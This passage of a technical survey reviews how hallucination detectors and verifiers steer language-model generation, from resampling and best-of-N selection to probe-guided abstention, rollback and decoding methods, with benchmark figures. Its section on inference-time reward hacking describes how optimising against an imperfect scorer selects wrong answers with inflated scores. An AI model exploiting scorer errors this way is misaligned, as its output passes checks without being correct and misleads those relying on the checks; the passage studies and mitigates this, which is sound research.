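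Real verdicts aren't independent, so the benefit of requiring agreement would usually be smaller. If a wrong answer either always or never fools the verifier, repeating the check changes nothing. Iyengar proves that, with many draws, extra majority checks lower accuracy exactly when they multiply $b$ by a larger factor than $a$. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500 mathematics problems but not on GPQA science questions. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a similar finding that nine leading models used as judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

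If the verifier outputs a score, a stricter threshold is another option. It lowers both $a$ and $b$ and improves accuracy only if $a/b$ rises. The ROC curve plots $a$ against $b$ for every threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the curve's shape determines the accuracy of both redrawing and best-of-N on a given question. It also finds that redrawing does better for the same compute.

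The maximum accuracy that either method can reach depends on the strict end of the ROC curve, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, so two detectors with the same AUROC can lead to very different maximum accuracies. Results from a few draws don't reveal the maximum either, as Gupta and Joshi note.

### Programs that pass the tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured such a limit on short programming tasks. They used the tests that came with each task as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether a program was really correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

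The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on one benchmark and 50 on another. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so even unlimited draws would not let these models match its accuracy.

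Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed. When this penalty was 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even if the draws themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty for errors was large enough, the best number of draws was zero.

A simple model with two kinds of task explains why late draws are risky. With values based on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them with probability 0.87 per draw. The rest are hard, with probability 0.13. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one:

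| Draw | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that a program that passes is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program costs as much as a correct one is worth, the system should stop after two draws.

These results assume that the model starts afresh each time. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent that reads the error message and repairs its program, because its chance of success can rise with each attempt. The results also treat the human-written tests as free of false alarms, which a language model's own verdicts rarely are.

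### Why best-of-N can get worse

Best-of-N draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the one with the best score. Drawing more answers can reduce accuracy, even on a single question.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a detector scores them above nearly all the wrong ones. But one in every thousand answers is wrong and gets the highest score. The detector's AUROC is 0.998. Best-of-N accuracy rises from 50% with one draw to 99% with ten. It then falls to 90% with a hundred and 37% with a thousand, because a larger batch is more likely to contain one of these high-scoring wrong answers.

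Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound of this kind. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of the score over the model's answers, and let $C$ measure how rarely the model produces the answers one wants. If the goal is simply a right answer, $C = 1/p$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and provided that $N$ is large enough compared with $C$, best-of-N falls short of the goal by at most

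$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

More draws shrink the first term because they are more likely to include a good answer, but they increase the second because they are also more likely to include an answer with a badly inflated score. The researchers construct cases in which the loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, but this is a worst case and many detectors will do better.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as $N$ grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Despite the theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", quality can keep rising indefinitely, and a decline is inevitable only if the best-scored answers are bad enough.

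The question is therefore what the very top of the ranking looks like. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the expected quality of best-of-N as

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Here $u$ is an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, and $Q(u)$ is the average quality at that position. With $N = 64$, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of the ranking, and that 1% has little effect on an average measure such as AUROC.

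Gui and colleagues then assume that a score is the true quality plus an independent random error. What happens as $N$ grows depends on how common very large errors are:

- With normally distributed errors, best-of-N keeps improving. Huge errors are so rare that an extreme score is strong evidence of quality.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are heavier, it levels off. If half of the answers are right (quality 1, against 0 for wrong ones) and the error has scale 1, it stops at 73%.
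- With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's $t$ distribution, it eventually falls back to the quality of a random answer, because nearly every extreme score is the result of a large error.

If the detector's errors are not independent of answer quality but larger for bad answers than for good ones, best-of-N can do worse than picking at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

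Declines were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model (a model trained to score answers), with 32 answers per question. In six of them, the answers ranked in the top eighth were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Only one of the 65 showed a clear rise followed by a fall. It peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 points by 32 draws. In three others, every draw after the first made the result worse.

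### Remedies for best-of-N

One remedy is to stop the best score from always winning. InferenceTimePessimism, proposed by Huang, Block and colleagues, multiplies each answer's original probability by the weight

$$w = \max\left(\frac{r - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right)$$

where $r$ is its score, $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff chosen so that the weights average 1. Suppose a model gives five answers equally often, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the cutoff is 0.4, and the method returns the first three answers with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Best-of-N with many draws would almost always return the first, and would be wrong almost every time if that score were a mistake.

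With a fixed $\beta$ and enough draws, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as $N$ grows. But the best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown.

Khalaf and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-N that picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda$ now sets how strongly to favour high scores. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Their HedgeTune algorithm sets $N$ or $\lambda$ close to the turning point, but it needs examples with both the detector's score and the true quality.

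Gui and colleagues cap $N$. They use half of the labelled questions to decide whether the top of the ranking is worse than average and where to set the cap, then test the cap on the other half. In the six bad combinations, this gained 9.2 points over always drawing 32 answers. The method gives no evidence about values of $N$ larger than those tested.

### Learning from correct examples alone

The analysis so far takes a detector's error rates as given. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn to make no errors. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector receives true statements from the actual world, one after another, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step, it outputs a guess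 about whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the detector could also identify the actual world. A classic result in learning theory rules that out for most lists of worlds. For example, suppose that only statements 1 to $n$ are true in world $n$, that all statements are true in one further world, and that the language model produces every statement.

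1. Show the detector statement 1 over and over. It might be in world 1, where the model produces false statements, so at some point it has to report a hallucination.
2. Then show it statement 2 over and over until it reports a hallucination again, then statement 3, and so on.
3. If this goes on forever, every statement appears, so all of them are true. The model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps reporting that it does.

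(The paper offers a different example, in which the possible sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. That one doesn't work, because the smallest number in the sequence eventually reveals which set it is.)

If the detector is instead given every statement marked true or false, it can succeed for any list of worlds. It only needs to guess "no hallucinations" until it reaches a statement that is marked false and that the model would produce.

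This gives some support for training probes on labelled errors, as Obeso and colleagues did, but the theorem covers only a single verdict on the whole model, which is much less than a useful detector must provide. It sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs and does not cover statements that nobody has labelled yet. The impossibility result also matters little in practice, because it rules out only a guarantee of eventually being right in every possible world, which a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 does not provide anyway.

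### Checking partial text

A verifier that can assess unfinished text can greatly reduce the number of calls to the model. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) defines a perfect verifier as a program that accepts a partial text exactly when some continuation would make it correct. Suppose only one sequence of $D$ symbols is correct, and the model picks each symbol by tossing a coin. Checking only finished sequences takes $2^D D$ calls on average, while checking after every symbol, and redrawing that symbol if the verifier rejects it, takes an average of $2D$. For 20 symbols, this reduces the average from about 21 million calls to 40.

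With an imperfect verifier, small errors can build up. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example in which a text may contain the letters A and B but not C, and A and B should be equally common. If the verifier scores any text that ends in A 10% too high, the system picks A 52.4% of the time. After 100 letters, the average number of As is about half a standard deviation too high, which is hard to notice. After 10,000 letters, it is almost five standard deviations too high, so the distribution of outputs is far from the correct one. Every text still obeys the rule, so in this case the verifier's error skews the choice among valid texts but does not produce invalid ones.

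In the second example, the score arrives one step late, so it can't help choose the next token but does show whether the previous one was a mistake. Only a system that can delete tokens can use this information. The same delay is common with factual errors. For example, a detector may recognise a wrong date only after the last digit.

Their algorithm, VGB, makes deletion part of a random walk. Half of the time, it stays where it is, which the proof requires. Otherwise it chooses between deleting the last token and adding a new one:

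- The weight for deleting is the score of the current text.
- The weight for adding a particular token is the model's probability for that token times the score of the text with the token added.

If the current text scores 0.6 but its continuations average 0.2, the last token was probably a mistake, and 75% of the moves are deletions. If the two scores are equal, half of the moves are deletions.

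Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors no longer build up if the scores of partial texts are always within a fixed factor of the true values and the finished text can be checked exactly. The output can then come as close as one likes to the right distribution, but the number of steps for a text of $H$ tokens grows roughly as $H^3$, or $H^2$ with a known improvement, compared with $H$ for ordinary generation. For 500 tokens, $H^2$ is 250,000.

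A second theorem drops the exact final check and requires the scores to be accurate only on average over good texts. The bound on the number of steps then grows as $H^5$, and the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm won't make typical good texts too rare. It may still produce many bad ones. The researchers also show that no efficient algorithm can have a useful guarantee if the scores are known only to have a small average squared error, which is what training usually aims for.

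### Long answers with true and false claims

Most of these results treat an answer as either right or wrong. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, each true with probability 0.95, and a verifier checks each one with Gemma's rates. If the claims and verdicts are independent, 13% of drafts contain no false claims. Redrawing the whole answer until every claim passes takes about four drafts, and 76% of the accepted answers still contain at least one false claim. Redrawing each rejected claim separately gives the same accuracy, 96.5% per claim, but requires generating only about 4% more claims than a single draft.

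Redrawing whole answers also favours short ones. At these rates, a draft with ten claims passes 70% of the time, and one with 40 claims passes 24% of the time. If the model writes both kinds equally often, about three quarters of the accepted answers will be short. The formulas don't measure the information that short answers leave out.

The claims in a real answer aren't independent either. A wrong birthplace early in a biography can lead to a wrong school later, and redrawing only the school won't fix the birthplace. Some claims have a $p$ close to zero because the model never learned the fact. Redrawing such a claim until the verifier accepts it produces a convincing error, so abstaining is better.

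As Stroebl and colleagues point out, CoVe doesn't fit the acceptance formula because it revises one answer instead of accepting or rejecting several. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply. A verification question can bring up a fact that would rarely appear in a draft, but a bad revision can also make the answer worse than any draft a selection rule could choose.

A different difficulty with backtracking is that a perfect verifier, in Botta and colleagues' sense, would reject every continuation of a text that contains a false claim, because none could make the whole text correct. A system that tolerates a few errors needs a score that predicts the quality of the finished answer, including what the answer omits. The strongest guarantee for VGB also depends on an exact check of the finished text, and a system that had such a check for factual writing would have little need for a hallucination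 detector.

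## Experiments with a detector guiding generation

A system can respond to a high detector score by stopping, choosing a different continuation, or going back to rewrite. It can also generate several complete answers and keep the one with the lowest score. When scores guide generation in these ways, each false alarm makes the system withhold an answer, drop a true detail, or generate text twice.

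### Stopping and abstaining

Obeso and colleagues use the simplest rule. Their LoRA probe scores each token as the model writes it. As soon as one score passes a threshold, the program stops the answer and returns "I don't know" instead. They tested the rule on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that these models mostly get wrong. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

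| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

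Per 100 questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave about 21 correct and 55 wrong answers without the probe, and just under 10 of each with it. Using the probe is better than answering freely if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. But if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a correct answer does good, refusing every question would be better still. A stricter threshold would suit that case but would leave even fewer answers. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical for everyday use.

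The probe's additions to the model could also damage its writing. Without a penalty for changing the output, a judge preferred the altered Llama-3.1-8B to the original in only 36% of comparisons, and its MMLU score fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the recommended penalty, the figures were 53% and 71.2%, and the probe detected errors almost as well as without it.

SimpleQA answers are short, and the same rule would work badly on the long texts for which Obeso and colleagues designed the probe. With a false alarm rate of 10% per entity, and assuming false alarms are independent, the model would finish an entirely correct answer containing 40 names and dates only 1.5% of the time. A system for long text needs a way to handle a suspicious passage and continue.

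### Lookback Lens: choosing the next few words

One early method of this kind is for summaries and other answers based on a document. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector that uses only attention. At every step, each of the model's attention heads spreads its weight over the tokens so far, and these weights determine how much each token contributes to the next prediction. For one head, let $A_{\text{doc}}$ be the average weight on a token of the prompt and document, and $A_{\text{new}}$ the average weight on a token that the model has written itself. The lookback ratio is

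$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{doc}}}{A_{\text{doc}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

If an attention head gives a 100-token document a total weight of 0.8 and ten new tokens the other 0.2, the average weight per token is 0.008 for the document and 0.02 for the new tokens. The ratio is the document's average divided by the sum of the two averages, or 0.29. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each step gives 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratios over a passage and feeds the averages into a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the document supports the passage.

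The ratios at a given step are the same whichever token comes next, so the detector can't choose single tokens. It chooses short passages instead:

1. The model draws $k$ different continuations of the text so far. In the main experiment, $k$ was 8 and each continuation had eight tokens.
2. The detector scores each one from its average ratios $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_j$.
3. The program appends the continuation with the highest score, $C^* = \arg\max_j F(\bar{\mathbf{v}}_j)$, and discards the rest.
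4. The process repeats until the answer ends.

In one news summary, ordinary decoding added a sum of "$100m (£64m)" that was not in the article. The detector gave low scores to continuations with invented details like this.

Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on summaries from one news dataset and used it to guide the summarizing of 1,000 articles from another, XSum. GPT-4o judged 49.0% of the ordinary summaries and 58.6% of the guided ones to be free of unsupported content. When the model answered questions from supplied documents, guidance raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%.

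A comparison with a second detector is at least as interesting as the gain. It used the model's activations and looked much better on held-out data from the training set:

| Detector choosing the passages | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, moved to question answering | XSum summaries without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | – | – | 49.0% |
| Activations, layer 28 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 48.9% |
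| Lookback Lens | 0.85 | 0.66 | 58.6% |

Both detectors selected from the same eight continuations per step, so sampling alone does not explain the improvement. The detector with the higher AUROC on familiar data was the one that didn't help. A text-based entailment model trained on the same small dataset did worse than no detector (44.1%).

The model generates eight passages for every one it keeps, although it can do so in parallel. If all eight are wrong, the detector can only pick the one with the best score. The detector also scores each summary as a whole, so a summary could pass by omitting difficult material. These results are from Llama 2, and the 58.6% figure is now only of historical interest.

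### HalluCana: checking before and during a biography

*HALLUCANA* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) studied models writing from memory, with no document to consult. It trained small classifiers on the model's activations and used them to intervene twice.

The first check comes before the model has written anything. A classifier reads the activations at the last token of the request, and the system abstains if the score is too low. The second works like this:

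1. The program watches the entropy of the next-token probabilities and intervenes only where it is high. In a sentence about King Charles being born in Buckingham Palace, for example, the model commits itself at "Buckingham", and "Palace" then follows almost automatically.
2. At such a point, it takes the three most likely next tokens and lets the model continue each for up to eight tokens, enough to complete a short statement.
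3. A classifier scores the three continuations. The program vetoes any that fall below a threshold.
4. Among the rest, it picks the token with the best combination of model score and classifier score. If it has vetoed all three, it writes a full stop.

In the test, Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, wrote biographies of 500 people. The last column gives the number of tokens the model processed per fact in the finished text, with each token it only read counted as half.

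| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography | Requests answered | Tokens per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 25.4 | 15.2 | 100% | 7.8 |
| Beam search | 29.9 | 11.7 | 94.2% | 53.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, then abstain | 32.6 | 15.3 | 66.9% | 298.5 |
| HalluCana, first check only | 30.3 | 15.1 | 71.7% | 7.9 |
| HalluCana, both checks | 36.0 | 14.4 | 56.3% | 47.1 |

HalluCana reports a sixfold saving in computation over SelfCheckGPT, but it needs six times as much computation as simply writing the biography.

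HalluCana also refuses nearly half the requests. Multiplying the columns gives a rough count for 100 requests, with the same caution about averages as for the CoVe biographies. Greedy decoding produces about 390 supported and 1,130 unsupported facts, while HalluCana produces about 290 supported and 520 unsupported. HalluCana therefore removes over half of the unsupported facts and a quarter of the supported ones, and nearly two thirds of the remaining facts are unsupported.

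Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and continues the most probable ones, is a fairer comparison because it uses about as much computation as HalluCana. Its output contains about 330 supported and 770 unsupported facts. Beam search therefore achieves more than half of HalluCana's reduction in unsupported facts without using a detector.

The first check is attractive because it takes almost no computation. Li and colleagues found that it worked best when they trained its classifier on counts of how often the names in a question appeared together in Falcon's training data, without any labels for right and wrong. The check therefore seems to detect mainly whether the model's training data contained much about a subject. That is useful for deciding whether to start a biography but little help in judging any one sentence in it.

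Restricting the second check to uncertain points was essential. The full system answered 48.6% of requests about a smaller set of people. When the classifier ran at every token, the system answered only 16.4%, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm, but the average FActScore rose by less than three points.

### DESCAPE: scoring every candidate token

A method from September 2026 avoids the test continuations. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, start from the finding that certain middle layers matter for recalling facts. They switch off part of the computation in those layers and measure how much the probability of a candidate token $v$ drops:

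$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, $\delta$ is 2.3. It is close to zero for words like "the" and higher for names and numbers. Extreme values are more common when the name or number is wrong.

Running the model twice per token would be slow, so they train a small probe to predict $\delta$ from the ordinary activations. Their system, DESCAPE, then runs a beam search in which each candidate token scores

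$$\log p(v) - \alpha\,\max(0,\ \hat\delta(v) - \tau) + \gamma\,\bigl[\tau_f \le \hat\delta(v) < \tau\bigr]$$

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A token with a moderately high predicted value $\hat\delta$ gets a bonus $\gamma$, and one with a value above the threshold $\tau$ gets a penalty that grows with the excess. In the paper's illustration, this changes the choice from "Finland", which the model ranked higher, to the correct "Estonia".

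The results vary a great deal between models:

| Model | FActScore: ordinary | Beam search | DESCAPE | TriviaQA exact match: ordinary | Beam search | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 | 35.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.6 |

FActScore rose by 20 points on Llama, but on the other two models, beam search without the probe did slightly better. The gain would be the most impressive result in this area if it appeared on more than one model. The main results also don't report the number of facts per biography, so the Llama texts may have become shorter. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's exact matches fell from 10.1% to 1.8%, though this drop is probably less serious than it looks. A score for overlapping words fell only from 25.2 to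 23.4, so the model may have given many of the same answers with extra words.

The reported latency overhead is small, at 1.10×, so the method may still be worth trying even if it works on only one model in three, provided it is tested on the model in question. The two thresholds separate "factual" from "suspicious" values of the same signal, and there is no obvious reason why thresholds that work for one model should suit another.

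### Monitoring Decoding: a tree of replacement tokens

The methods described so far choose text before committing to it. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) lets the model write a few tokens, then replaces them if they look wrong to a detector. The detector is a larger model from the same family, such as Llama-3-70B for Llama-3-8B.

Let $p$ be the probability that the small model gave a token, and $p^*$ the probability that the large one gives it. The score of a short passage is

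$$r = \sum_{s} w_s\,\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)}$$

where the weight $w_s$ is 1 divided by the length of the text up to that token, so earlier tokens count slightly more. The passage stays if $\min(1, r)$ exceeds $\gamma_0\sum_s w_s$. In effect, the program asks whether the average ratio is above a threshold $\gamma_0$. A low ratio means that the small model was much more confident than the large one.

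If the passage fails, the program builds a tree:

1. It goes back to the start of the passage and takes the small model's most probable next tokens (two in the main experiments).
2. It scores them by the same ratio and keeps the best few.
3. It extends each surviving path in the same way, scores the longer paths, and prunes again.
4. When the paths are as long as the rejected passage, the best one takes its place, and the small model continues from there.

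Suppose the small model gives "1931" a probability of 0.8 and "1932" 0.15, while the large model gives them 0.2 and 0.7. The ratios of the large model's probabilities to the small model's are 0.25 and 4.7, so "1932" replaces "1931". The token that needs replacing may also come before the error. In the paper's opening example, changing the first token of an answer from "24" to "It" led the model to write a different sentence, which was correct.

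The ratio measures disagreement between the models, not the large model's confidence. A token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.02 has a ratio of 20, although it is very unlikely under both models. Drawing candidates only from the small model's top-ranked tokens keeps most such cases out of the tree.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (search queries) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64.8 → 72.1 | 36.6 → 40.5 | 24.2 → 27.5 |
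| Llama-3-8B | 72.4 → 80.8 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 81.4 → 85.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.0 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 31.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

These figures are percentages of correct answers, and the system doesn't abstain, so the gains are additional correct answers. Methods that sample eight whole answers and combine them gained less on most tasks and took longer. On TruthfulQA, answers also became more truthful without becoming noticeably less informative, except with Llama-3, where informativeness dropped by about one point.

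A system that can run the 70-billion-parameter model as a monitor could also let it answer the question, but Chang and colleagues don't include that baseline in their main comparison. The large model would probably have scored higher by itself, since it has the facts that the small one lacks. The main argument for Monitoring Decoding is therefore speed, because a model can score several tokens in a single pass but has to write them one at a time. Even this advantage is unclear, because Chang and colleagues didn't time the large model and their timings for monitoring are inconsistent. They report 114 milliseconds per token, which is 5.7 times as long as the small model's greedy decoding, but also a throughput of 19 tokens per second, which would make monitoring only 2.7 times as slow. The two figures agree for the other methods.

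### Rolling back objects in image descriptions

A detector that uses the model's internal signals can also trigger a rewrite. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) tried this on models that describe images, which often mention objects that aren't there. Their detector is a logistic regression on three measures of the model's confidence and on how much attention each head gives to the image and to the first token of the prompt, where heads tend to put surplus attention.

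After the model has written the name of an object, the procedure is:

1. The verifier estimates the risk that the object is absent. Below the threshold, writing continues as usual.
2. Above it, the program restores the state from just before the object's name.
3. It blocks that word and its synonyms, and the model continues from there.

Blocking the word is necessary because greedy decoding from the same state would otherwise write the same word again.

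Yang and colleagues set the threshold on separate images so that the verifier would pass 90% or 70% of the objects that were present, which correspond to false alarm rates of 10% and 30%. Each cell in the table gives two percentages from the AMBER test set: the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, then the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

| Model | No verifier | 90% setting | 70% setting |
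|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 / 51.0 | 4.4 / 50.8 | 2.8 / 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.4 / 68.4 | 1.9 / 55.6 | 1.8 / 40.4 |
| Shikra-7B | 11.4 / 51.1 | 4.3 / 47.4 | 3.4 / 37.3 |

With LLaVA, the milder setting barely reduces coverage. Moving to the stricter one removes a little more error but also a quarter of the coverage. With Qwen2-VL, the milder setting lowers coverage by almost 13 points, and the stricter one lowers it by another 15 while reducing error by 0.1. The paper's headline claim that the method preserves coverage depends on the LLaVA results.

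LLaVA lost little coverage even though the verifier should reject one real object in ten, probably because the model mentions something else after a rollback, often another real object. The descriptions didn't get shorter, and at an even milder setting (98%) coverage rose slightly, to 52.5%.

The verifier was trained on one list of everyday objects, and its effect was smaller on different images with independently checked labels. The share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9% at the 90% setting and to 5.0% at the 70% setting, where coverage dropped from 20.0% to 15.5%. These captions were about 12 words long, compared with 100 in one of the other tests, so there was also less to correct. Only 15% of captions triggered a rollback at the 90% setting, but the average time per caption still rose by 61%, from 1.69 to 2.73 seconds.

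Changing only the verifier made a large difference to the results. A verifier that used only the confidence measures had an AUROC of 0.70, and rollback with it raised the share of absent objects in LLaVA's descriptions from 7.8% to 8.5%. Adding attention to the first token raised the AUROC to 0.887 and cut the share of absent objects to 6.3%. Adding attention to the image as well barely changed the AUROC, at 0.892, but cut the share to 4.7%. The verifier's performance near the threshold evidently matters more than its average over all thresholds, which is what AUROC measures.

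This may not carry over well to factual text. In a description, the model can replace a doubtful object with another one, and readers won't miss it. But if someone asks when a bridge opened and the program blocks "1931", the model has to give another year, and it will guess again if it never learned the right one. The program would also need to recognise which words in a text are claims, which is easy with a list of objects and much harder with biographies.

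### Does uncertainty help a rollback?

Rolling back requires deciding whether something is wrong and how far back to go. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) separated these decisions. It tested only program code, where running the program can show whether something is wrong.

After each new line, the system checks the syntax, runs the partial program on the tests the model is allowed to use, and looks for repetition. If something fails, it goes back to the line given in the error message. If that location is unusable or has already failed twice in a row, it goes back to the statement with the highest uncertainty, usually measured by token entropy. It also makes the failed continuation slightly less likely the next time. The finished program counts as correct if it passes a separate set of hidden tests.

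The cleanest comparison used CodeLlama-7B on the 164 problems of HumanEval, with the same token limit for each strategy:

| After a failure | Problems solved | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 38 | 1,224 |
| Go back to the reported line | 53 | 935 |
| Also use uncertainty to choose the place | 68 | 644 |

In a separate run that also varied the other components, ordinary decoding solved 23% of the problems. Rolling back based on uncertainty solved 27%, rolling back based on test feedback solved 33%, and using both solved 39%, about ten problems more than test feedback alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from the error messages, and uncertainty helped where those messages pointed to the wrong place.

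Wu and colleagues also report that 86% of the places chosen by uncertainty were within three lines of the reported error, in the cases where they could compare the two. Many HumanEval solutions are only a few lines long, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. On 90 harder competition problems, the full system solved four and the two alternatives solved two each.

In factual text, the hard part is determining whether to go back, because a false date raises no error message. The uncertainty score would have to determine this as well as where to go back to. The 27% variant is the nearest equivalent, but it worked on code, where the next line often depends strictly on the last.

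### Choosing among finished answers

A detector can also run after the model has finished generating. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a small language model that takes a question and a complete solution and scores every token by how likely it is to belong to an error. TokenHD writes no explanation, so it checks a solution in a single pass.

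The TokenHD experiments used the detector's scores for best-of-N selection, choosing among ten solutions to each mathematics problem that the model had failed at first. A majority vote chose a correct solution for 25.8% of the problems, while TokenHD did so for at least 31.8%. Perfect selection would have reached 56.4%, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the ten. At 31.8%, the detector closes about a fifth of the gap between voting and perfect selection, and it fails to choose a correct solution for over 40% of the problems where one is available.

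Choosing problems that the model had failed also puts the vote at a disadvantage, because the model's most common answer is wrong more often on such problems. The detector's lead would probably be smaller over all problems. TokenHD also marked errors much less accurately in Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions than in those of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote TokenHD's training examples, so the advantage may not carry over to another model. The experiments don't test facts recalled from memory, for which often none of the ten samples contains a correct answer.

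### Gains, losses and running costs

The studies report their gains in different units, so the next table converts some of them into changes relative to the same model without a detector. Abstracts tend to leave out the figures in the third column.

| Method and test | Wrong content | Correct content | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and abstain, Llama-3.3-70B, SimpleQA | −83% of wrong answers | −55% of correct answers | No extra text |
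| HalluCana, Falcon-7B, biographies | −54% of unsupported facts | −24% of supported facts | 6 times as much per fact |
| Rollback (90% setting), LLaVA, AMBER | −44% in the rate of absent objects | Coverage almost unchanged | 1.6 times as long, on short captions |
| Rollback (90% setting), Qwen2-VL, AMBER | −74% in the rate of absent objects | −19% in coverage | Not timed separately |
| Lookback Lens, Llama-2-7B, XSum | −19% of faulty summaries | +20% of sound summaries | 8 candidates per passage |
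| Monitoring Decoding, Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | −21% of wrong answers | +11% of correct answers | 2.7 or 5.7 times as slow, plus a 70B model |

The two methods that added correct answers both drew on correct information beyond the small model's memory. Lookback Lens used an article in the prompt, and Monitoring Decoding used a model ten times the size. HalluCana and the stopping rule used only the model's own activations, and they reduced errors largely by reducing how much the model generated. DESCAPE's biographies on Llama could be an exception, but we can't tell without the number of facts.

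Extra computation would have produced some improvement even without a detector. Beam search alone improved the biographies in HalluCana and Llama's TriviaQA results in DESCAPE, where it beat the detector by 14 points. Studies that compare only with greedy decoding therefore overstate the detector's contribution.

The need for access to the model also limits these methods. TokenHD needs only the text, so anyone can run it on a commercial model's output. The others need access that commercial services rarely give, and some need to stop the model mid-sentence and return it to an earlier point in the text.

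## Self-revision trained and selected by probes

Lookback Lens and the other detector-guided methods choose or block text, but they don't teach the model to repair its own errors. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to do both. The model re-examines claims in a separate prompt, somewhat as in Chain-of-Verification, but probes select those claims and the revisions to keep. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, also used the probes' scores to train the model to write better revisions. They call the method RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards).

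The main result is a 58% reduction in unsupported claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Less than a quarter of that reduction came from the revisions fixing the errors they addressed.

### One claim through the system

In one test answer, the model cited *Machine learning*, a 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. There is no such book. The system dealt with the citation like this:

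1. *Locate.* A probe estimates whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. This marks where the citation begins and ends.
2. *Score.* Another probe reads the activations across the whole citation and estimates the probability that it is unsupported. The system flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
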